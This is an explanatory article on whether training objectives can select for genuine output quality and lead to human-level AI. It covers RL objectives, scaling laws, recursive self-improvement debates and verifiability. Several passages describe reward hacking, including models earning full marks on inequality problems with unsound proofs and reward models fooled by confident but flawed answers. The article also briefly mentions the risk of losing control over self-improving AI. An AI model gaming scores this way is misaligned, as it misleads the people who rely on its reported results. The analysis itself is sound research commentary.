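# Whether current machine learning can optimise for output quality and reach human-level intelligence

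## The three questions and how present systems are trained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level intelligence, is a machine's ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. The companies trying to build it mostly start from a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that produces text a small piece at a time. The model gets its skills from training rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers choose a quantity, called the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise or lower it.

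Whether this can lead to human-level intelligence depends on three questions. Can such a procedure select for good outputs rather than ones that merely score well? Does evolution, which produced human brains without foresight, show that a machine can reach that level too? And does closing the remaining gap mainly require more computation, or a new idea about learning?

The answers depend on one another. If no available objective favours good outputs, more computation will only make a model better at the wrong thing, and no budget will bring it to human level. The usual reply is that evolution produced mathematicians by selecting for leaving descendants, which has no obvious connection to mathematics. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so anyone who accepts this reply still has to say whether a company can afford the same route or needs a shortcut.

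### What human level means

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. The number of definitions has grown since then.

OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, describes AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018.

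*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weights them equally, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. On this test, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzle benchmarks, defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, which the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels under one of two test set-ups. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra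 an AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

A machine could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a machine that did most office work from a fixed stock of skills but took a month to learn an unfamiliar card game might meet OpenAI's definition, but would certainly fail ARC Prize's.

Definitions of human-level intelligence also differ in how demanding they are. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, so that a system above the median on all ten of their mental faculties matches at least half of those people. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter standard: a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least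 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Four months after the survey closed, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. Much of the apparent gap between 2026 and 2050 comes from disagreement about what the term means.

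Some of the confusion comes from treating breadth and level of ability as the same thing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman but narrow ability, and the first large language models as general though barely articulate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, calls the whole family of definitions inconsistent, on the ground that human cognition is itself specialised and so cannot be the measure of "general". This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it barely weakens the comparison with humans, since one can ask whether a machine does what people do without supposing that people can do everything.

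### Quality, score and gradient descent

Output quality is how good an answer, proof or program is, as judged by competent people or by what happens when somebody uses it. Training procedures cannot measure quality directly, so they use a score computed by a formula or program. Score and quality can differ. When a model earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, researchers call this reward hacking.

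Nearly all present systems learn by gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(\theta)$ for an objective that should go down. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the rate at which $L$ would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$. The procedure then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers $L$,

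$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats this on fresh data a great many times. (To raise an objective, flip the sign.) Each step uses only the local slope, so the procedure involves no plan and no picture of the finished model. It also takes the objective as given: if $L$ measures something slightly different from what the engineers wanted, the model gets better at the slightly different thing.

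### One question under three objectives

A model might be asked to prove that $a+b \ge 2\sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. A short proof starts from the square $(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2$, which cannot be negative, and multiplies it out to get $a+b-2\sqrt{ab} \ge 0$. What a model gains by writing this proof depends on the stage of training.

The earliest and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. The objective is next-token cross-entropy:

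$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the data $D$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or fragment of a word), and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. *Listwise Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training methods, writes the probability a language model assigns to a whole text as a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

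For the inequality, pretraining rewards the model for predicting whatever people wrote after such a request. Often that is the correct proof, but sometimes it is a forum post with a sign error, and the formula gives the wrong tokens the same weight as the right ones. Quality enters only through the choice of data. Engineers use this deliberately when they continue training, with the same formula, on solutions written by experts. Even then, the model may learn the procedure more than the correctness. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) reports that randomly corrupting a quarter of the expert explanations for a financial text-matching task, while keeping the overall pattern of reasoning intact, had minimal effect on performance. However, that task follows one fixed routine, unlike competition mathematics.

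A model trained on prediction can do more than repeat its training text, because predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that word prediction is a special task because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, is unimpressed and thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and learned better from it.

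After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs and the procedure makes highly scored ones more likely. In one version the score comes from a reward model, a second model that engineers train on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. The objective, now a quantity to raise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

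The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, the request is $x$, the output is $y$ and the predicted rating is $r$. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, weighted by $\beta$. The penalty is used partly because the reward model was trained only on outputs that people rated, and its predictions become unreliable for outputs unlike those.

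Under this objective, the best answer to the inequality is the one the reward model predicts raters will like most. A clear, correct proof should score well, but so should a clear, confident proof with a gap that tired raters overlook. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, note that the usual reward model outputs a single number without first working through the argument. They say this makes it prone to reward hacking and limits its use on complex reasoning.

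The other version replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The formula keeps its shape, with $r$ giving way to a function $v$ that Pang and colleagues write as

$$v(y,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{extract}(y) = a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the known answer and $\mathrm{extract}(y)$ is the final answer that a program reads off from the model's text. The penalty term is optional here. Recent work often drops it by setting $\beta$ to zero, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* does the same.

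"Prove this inequality" has no final answer to extract. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a related question that has one, such as finding the largest constant $C$ for which $a+b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. A program can check that the answer is 2. But a model that tries $a=b=1$, sees that $C$ cannot exceed 2, and stops there gets full marks without showing anything about other values of $a$ and $b$.

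Sheng and colleagues measured how often something like this happens. They gave 29 models 200 new olympiad-level inequalities, scored the final answers, and then had other language models check the steps for flaws such as generalising from a toy case. xAI's Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions were judged correct when the steps counted too. The judges were imperfect (the one for arithmetic slips raised many false alarms), and the models date from mid-2025, so the figures do not describe the systems of 2026. They do show that the score for a piece of work can differ widely from its quality.

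Engineers can narrow the gap by asking for the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program verifies every step. A wrong proof then no longer passes, but clarity and interest remain unscored, and somebody has to translate the question correctly. Ordinary answer-checkers are cruder. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a widely used rule-based checker disagreed with OpenAI's model o3 about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, and o3 was right in 94% of them.

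Both kinds of reinforcement learning depend on what the starting model can already do, and the mathematics makes the dependence quite exact. *Sparsity Curse*, a 2026 paper on RLVR, gives the gradient of expected reward as the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over outputs that the model itself produces. If the checker gives every attempt at a problem zero, every term is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With the penalty in place there is also a formula for the best attainable model, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) states as

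$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus reweights what the starting model would have written anyway. Put in some illustrative numbers: a checker that gives 1 or 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, the ideal trained model solves it 99.6% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the figure is about 2%. If it never succeeds, the figure is zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, and practice on one problem can help with another, so whether reinforcement learning ever creates new abilities remains an empirical dispute, which researchers conduct largely in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

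### Natural selection in the same terms

Natural selection needs three ingredients. Individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. If a variant $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of a population and leaves $w_i$ offspring on average, then its share in the next generation, before any new mutations, is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\bar{w}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average over the whole population. This has the same form as the formula for the ideal trained model: an old frequency, times a factor for success, over a constant that keeps the total at one. In both cases a variant that starts at zero stays there.

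The resemblance has limits. Mutation and recombination keep supplying new variants blindly, whereas gradient descent computes which way to move each parameter. A deeper difference is that in reinforcement learning somebody wrote down $r$, or collected the ratings behind it, while nobody specified $w$. Thequantity $w$ is a count of descendants made afterwards. It shifts with the climate and the competition, and no part of the process represents it, let alone intelligence. Selection presumably did not reward proving the inequality at all. Whatever lets people prove it came along with abilities that did affect how many children their ancestors raised.

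### Compute, engineering and principle

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The simplest way to add compute is to let a trained model write more before it answers, but how much this helps varies. When Sheng and colleagues raised the limit on OpenAI's o1 from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens, its share of fully sound solutions stayed at 8.0%. Astra's score on the ARC Prize games, by contrast, rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting for reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. However, the setting is a poor measure of total computation, because Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", and the whole run at maximum effort cost less than the run at low effort ($26,098 against $38,166).

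Better engineering means getting more out of the same ideas. Astra scored 62.7% with a plain interface that let it carry forward only the notes it saved. When ARC Prize ran the same model through software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, the best score was 99.9%. This improvement involved no retraining and no new discovery about learning. Someone who saw only the lower score might well have taken it as evidence of a fundamental limit.

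A missing principle would be an idea about learning or intelligence that present methods lack and that more compute alone would not supply. The best-known candidate is continual learning, the lasting acquisition of new knowledge after deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. A missing principle would explain this result, but so would developers having concentrated on other things. The ARC Prize result is a reason to be careful about judging from outside which explanation is right.

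Views on these questions fall roughly into four camps. Some people think known methods will be enough, given more compute and steady refinement; earlier in 2026 Brockman already considered himself "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Others think training reaches high quality only on tasks where results can be scored and attempts repeated, such as programming and much of mathematics. A third group, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, believes that a principle is missing, and Marcus adds that the steady gains from scale are an observed pattern that is not guaranteed to continue. Finally, some theorists argue that learning human-level intelligence from data is provably intractable, so no feasible amount of compute could achieve it.

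## The view that known methods and more compute are enough

People who expect today's approach to reach human-level intelligence disagree about whether anything important is missing. Some, like Bob McGrew, former head of research at OpenAI, think researchers already have every basic idea they need. Others, like the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think present systems lack something important but expect automated AI research to find it, given enough computation. Both groups cite the same history as evidence.

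### General methods against built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of that history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claims that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built around human knowledge by a large margin.

His first case is chess. Most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

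Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because their projects are short. The available computation hardly changes over a year or two, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep benefiting from more computation.

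Sutton's examples are good evidence about which kind of method tends to win, but weaker evidence that anyone already has the winning method. The ideas behind them are very general, but people still had to come up with them. Somebody had to work out how a Go program could learn from playing itself, and the vision networks depend on convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton also picked his examples after the fact, and they don't include general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. He later became a critic of language models himself, so he clearly doesn't take his essay to show that they are sufficient.

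### Scaling laws

The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern, set out this claim after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although it was trained only to predict text.

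The hypothesis also had numbers behind it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the pretraining loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. For compute $C$, a scaling law of this kind has the form

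$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, $a\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible loss, and researchers fit the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ to measurements. Increasing compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, wherever you start.

If $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. A thousandfold increase removes about 29%, and halving the reducible loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million. This value of $\alpha$ is realistic, since the formula that *The Scaling Hypothesis* adopts for GPT-3 has an exponent of 0.048, though it leaves out the irreducible term.

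So the returns are dependable but very expensive, and they require data as well as hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$, which for ten times the compute means a model about 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text. Later work moved towards an even split, which requires much more text. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic, the sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. The believer replies that models will generate their own training data, since reinforcement learning can make use of a problem that a model solves only one time in a hundred.

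### From lower loss to new skills

Training for a low loss should produce skills because a model exhausts the easy ways of predicting text first and then has to learn harder ones. *The Scaling Hypothesis* follows this process in bits per character. Guessing at random among all possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits the model produces sentences that make sense. After that the gains are tiny, but they depend on harder things. Knowing whether "Janelle" takes "he" or "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers it by far less than that. People manage about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the gap between a model's loss and that figure contains everything the model fails to understand.

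A related argument is that the model wouldn't just memorise. Memorising sums is easier than learning arithmetic, but no table of sums can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, so with enough data the simplest accurate predictor is one that can add.

Both arguments concern what a model with a very low loss would have to be like, but they don't show that training will produce one, or that skills will arrive in a useful order on the way. Gwern recognised this. He worried that a model might need more text than exists, or might use its capacity on facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. His formula predicted that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do.

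Later experiments only partly support the step from lower loss to greater skill. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes some tasks on which models improve smoothly as the loss falls, and others on which they get worse, fluctuate, or show no trend. Changing the data, the task or the experimental set-up can change the relationship completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also cites a result that favours the scaling view, which is that loss corresponds to capability even across different architectures if the pretraining data stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge. Supporters of the scaling view can say with some confidence that more compute will lower the loss and that this usually helps, but they can only infer from past experience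 which abilities will appear and whether those will add up to human-level intelligence.

### McGrew and Amodei

In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew predicts that people looking back from 2035 will name three fundamental concepts: the transformer, scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. The transformer is the network design behind current language models, and it lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of the text. By reasoning, he means training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. He also expects models to get better at handling images and other media, but he expects no new fundamental concept.

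McGrew's evidence is what he saw inside OpenAI. By 2020, he says, the route was fairly obvious to people there: more pretraining, then images, then models that operate a computer, with early experiments on letting a model compute for longer before answering. Much of this then happened. But he also calls reasoning a "missing piece" that GPT-3 didn't have. By McGrew's own account, then, someone who said in 2019 that transformers and pretraining were enough would have been wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2025 could know that no further methods were needed.

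He describes a model's intelligence as growing with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. A big enough step in pretraining, he says, has to wait years for a new data centre. He also expected progress in reasoning to slow down as researchers used up the easy improvements. He is still optimistic because improvements in one subject can carry over to another, and he says that work on mathematics turns out to make a model better at legal reasoning.

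Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has stated his position mainly through forecasts. In 2023 he told Patel that a model which seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes that forecast and a later one, that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He also guessed in 2023 that a shortage of text would not stop progress, since there are many sources of data and many ways to generate more. These statements don't make clear whether he thinks new ideas are necessary. Anthropic has since turned its attention to machines that produce the ideas. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) treats AI that fully builds its own successors as a serious prospect, with large benefits and a greater risk of losing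 control.

### Patel's argument that compute will buy the ideas

Patel came to this position late. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he was "moderately bearish in the short term", and argued that training models on one verifiable skill after another made little sense if a human-like learner was close. By November 2026 he expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. His argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* is roughly as follows.

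1. Where a program can check answers and a model can practise thousands of times, machines have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
2. AI research has these same properties.
3. So machines will soon match the best human AI researchers, within a couple of years and possibly within months.
4. They will be so fast and numerous that they will fit many years of progress into one.
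5. The improvements will be general, so AI will acquire the abilities it now lacks.

The main evidence for the opening premise is progress in mathematics. Models failed at four-digit addition in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Patel concedes that these systems are much better at settling well-posed questions than at inventing theories or choosing what to ask. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and proved conjectures provide only part of it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by running the experiment.

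He adds that many advances in AI combine things people already knew. Researchers had identified attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, before the 2017 paper that introduced the design. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Douglas may be right, but he knows which combination worked, while a researcher in 2015 had many to choose from. We can't tell from this example how much work it would have taken to find the right one.

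Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel as saying that AIs already work at about ten times human speed and will also work nights and weekends, so each will do roughly 50 times as much per week as a person. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42.) How much progress that work produces depends on how much of the time the AIs spend waiting for large training runs, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

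### The objections Patel answered

Later that month, Patel answered readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the abilities Patel described. Patel largely agreed. He said current models are worse than people at almost everything, and a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't be his video editor. His argument requires only that machines become excellent at one job, AI research, because the results of that research would make them better at all the others.

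Cindy Wu raised a harder problem, which is that somebody has to define a metric before anyone can improve it. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Pretraining can be measured by the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. For general ability, one could time how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also pointed out that good ideas in AI tend to spread beyond their first use. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for generating text and images.

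Wu had also said that good data accounts for much of the progress. Patel replied with a study he had helped fund, which compared public training datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data contributed more than architecture to progress in pretraining. The datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. He therefore expects automated researchers to be able to make such improvements too.

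These two replies don't fit together very well. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss is a good guide to capability when the training data stays the same, but Patel says that most of the gains have come from changing the data. An automated researcher that tried thousands of datasets and kept whichever gave the lowest loss would be relying on loss where it is least reliable. Patel's video-game test would help, though Astra's results on the ARC Prize games show how much such a score can depend on the software around the model. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that AI doing AI research would by default concentrate on whatever it can measure.

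Still, Patel doesn't need perfect measures, since human researchers have made a lot of progress with flawed ones. The more serious doubts concern how much extra research effort will achieve. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* that a model which writes far more code than a person doesn't make him a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model's judgement is weakest. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. But METR, an independent evaluation organisation, concluded in November 2026 that AI was already responsible for much of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. In *AI researchers debate what we should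 do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### How the two forms could fail

McGrew's version is easier to refute. He would be wrong if human-level AI turned out to depend on a fundamental concept that wasn't on his list. Patel could accept that outcome, provided that machines found the concept. Pointing to something that current systems lack, such as continual learning, is therefore a direct objection to McGrew, but an objection to Patel would also have to argue that machines won't find what is missing.

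An objection to Patel has to argue that automated research won't find the missing idea. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, comes close to arguing this in the discussion with Schulman. He says the outcome depends on how far the best possible learner is from today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning. If it is close, a huge number of small, measurable improvements might get there. If it is far, early versions of the right idea may well score worse than a highly refined transformer, and a search that keeps only what improves the score will discard them. Being able to recognise a human-level learner at the end doesn't help much, because early versions would all fail that test and the search couldn't tell which were closer. A model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt gets zero for the same reason.

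## The view that training reaches high quality only where results can be scored and retried

O'Neill's worry about automated research applies to training in general. A procedure that learns only by comparing better attempts with worse ones will do very well at some kinds of work and make no progress at others. People who hold the middle view think this explains most of what present systems can and can't do. They accept that training can make a model better than the best human experts, but only at tasks the model can practise.

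### Karpathy's three conditions

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and worked on Tesla's Autopilot, describes what makes a task suitable for a machine to practise. He argues that anyone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether somebody could write down the rules, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers had to spell out every step. Today engineers state an objective instead, and gradient descent searches for a program that does well on it, so Karpathy thinks the question now is whether a machine can practise the task. The environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one).

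Reinforcement learning needs a score to learn from. The scoring has to be automatic because people can't grade millions of attempts, and a reward model used in their place has the weaknesses already described.

The model needs many attempts because success is usually rare at first. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, 63% in a hundred, and over 99% in five hundred. Patel reports in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that in GRPO, a common training method, the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. But the model has to start with some chance of success, which is why AI companies buy so many worked examples from experts. Patel found job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and he reckons that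 each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts.

Restarting matters because a score is mainly useful in comparison with other attempts at the same problem. GRPO makes this comparison by subtracting the average score from each attempt's score. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of ten attempts succeed, the average is 0.2. Before some rescaling, GRPO then pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.8 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.2. Because every attempt began from the same point, the differences in score must come from what the model did, apart from any randomness in the environment. If some attempts had succeeded only because they started from easier positions, the model would be trained to repeat actions that hadn't caused the success.

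Karpathy says that when a task doesn't meet these conditions, a model has to learn it by imitating people, which he considers weaker, or through generalisation, "fingers crossed". He thinks this is why progress has been so uneven, with mathematics and code far ahead of creative and strategic work.

Karpathy (2026) later qualified this view in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, saying that models improve at a task when it is verifiable and "labs care". His example is chess, which models got much better at between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He believes this was mainly because OpenAI had added a lot of chess games to the pretraining data, though some people took it for general progress. His qualification makes the evidence from programming harder to interpret, because code is both easy to check and very profitable.

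The conditions don't predict everything about mathematics either. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos recalls that AI missed a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad because that year's paper had two combinatorics problems. AI solved geometry in seconds by brute force, yet Olympiad problems of both kinds meet Karpathy's conditions about equally well. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, so the delay was short, but it suggests that the conditions identify where fast progress is possible rather than how fast it will be.

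### Why checking the result isn't enough

Computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications, is a better test of this view than programming. The results are easy to check, such as whether a parcel was ordered, and the companies badly want to automate office work. Yet in June 2026 Patel observed in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models were improving at computer use much more slowly than at code.

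His explanation is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can make huge numbers of attempts in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Engineers can make a thousand copies of a software project with a missing feature and have a separate copy of the model work on each. They can't do that with Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. They can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for models to practise on, but in June this still took a lot of manual work.

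Grindability is more or less Karpathy's first two conditions combined. Patel adds that these conditions matter as much as the score, and he finds a task that can be scored but doesn't meet them. This isn't a clean experiment, and Patel himself mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the roughly one million tokens that an hour of video takes up.

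He expects computer use to improve a great deal once models can themselves write convincing imitations of websites. He sees no similar solution for starting a company, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt takes months or years and changes the world in which the next would begin. Nobody can rerun a winning campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to find out which decisions mattered.

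A model could perhaps practise in a simulation of its own. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games this way, plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game. Patel says it would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar game. But he calls extending the method to real work speculative, because simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

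### Whether short tasks teach long ones

AI companies hope that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will pick up general habits, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, and use them in jobs that nobody can simulate. There is some support for this. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles learned, without being shown how, to break problems into steps and to go back and forth until they worked something out.

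Patel doubts that such habits transfer far enough. For the companies' bet to succeed, he says, a model trained this way and placed in Texas politics in 1948 would have to give better advice on winning the Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson could. His direct evidence is thin. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about how much text a model can handle, a much narrower matter than whether it can run a campaign.

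The researcher Nathan Lambert gives a better reason for doubt in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025). Training at the time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the harder tasks people hoped to train on would need 1 million to 100 million. When such an attempt gets a single score at the end, training must assign credit among its many steps, and harder tasks allow fewer attempts to learn from. Lambert also looked at how OpenAI described Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. He concluded that OpenAI had probably trained the model on the separate skills involved, and that its ability to carry out long tasks came from prompting it and letting it run.

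Lambert was only slightly pessimistic, though. He recalled that many researchers had expected training models in mathematics to require scores for intermediate steps, but simpler methods had prevailed at larger scale.

Models have since managed much longer work. Karpathy noticed in December 2025 that he could keep asking for bigger pieces of code and no longer had to correct them. By Patel's account, OpenAI's system spent 88 hours on its claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem. So task length is less of a barrier than it looked in 2025. But both examples come from fields where a model can test its work as it goes, which a company founder mostly can't do.

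By November, Patel expected far faster progress. He still held that AI reaches or passes human level in fields with plenty of measures a program can check, but he now counted AI research among those fields.

### Four tasks

The conditions give quite different results for four kinds of work.

| Task | Can a new attempt start from the same point? | Are many attempts cheap? | Can a program score each one? |
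|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, it can check every step |
| Software fix | Yes, on a copy of the project | Usually | Partly; tests show whether the code works, but not whether it is well written |
| Novel | Yes | Cheap to write, slow for people to read | Only roughly, by using other models as judges |
| Business strategy | No, because customers and competitors have moved on | No, each takes months or years | Partly; profit arrives late and depends on luck |

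A model can write a thousand novels, but no program can reliably pick out the good ones. A business strategy can eventually be scored by the money it makes, but nobody can go back and try another. Training models to write better novels would therefore require a better judge, and training them to devise better strategies would require a realistic market simulator. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. Experiments would have to show whether such scores stay reliable under heavy training.

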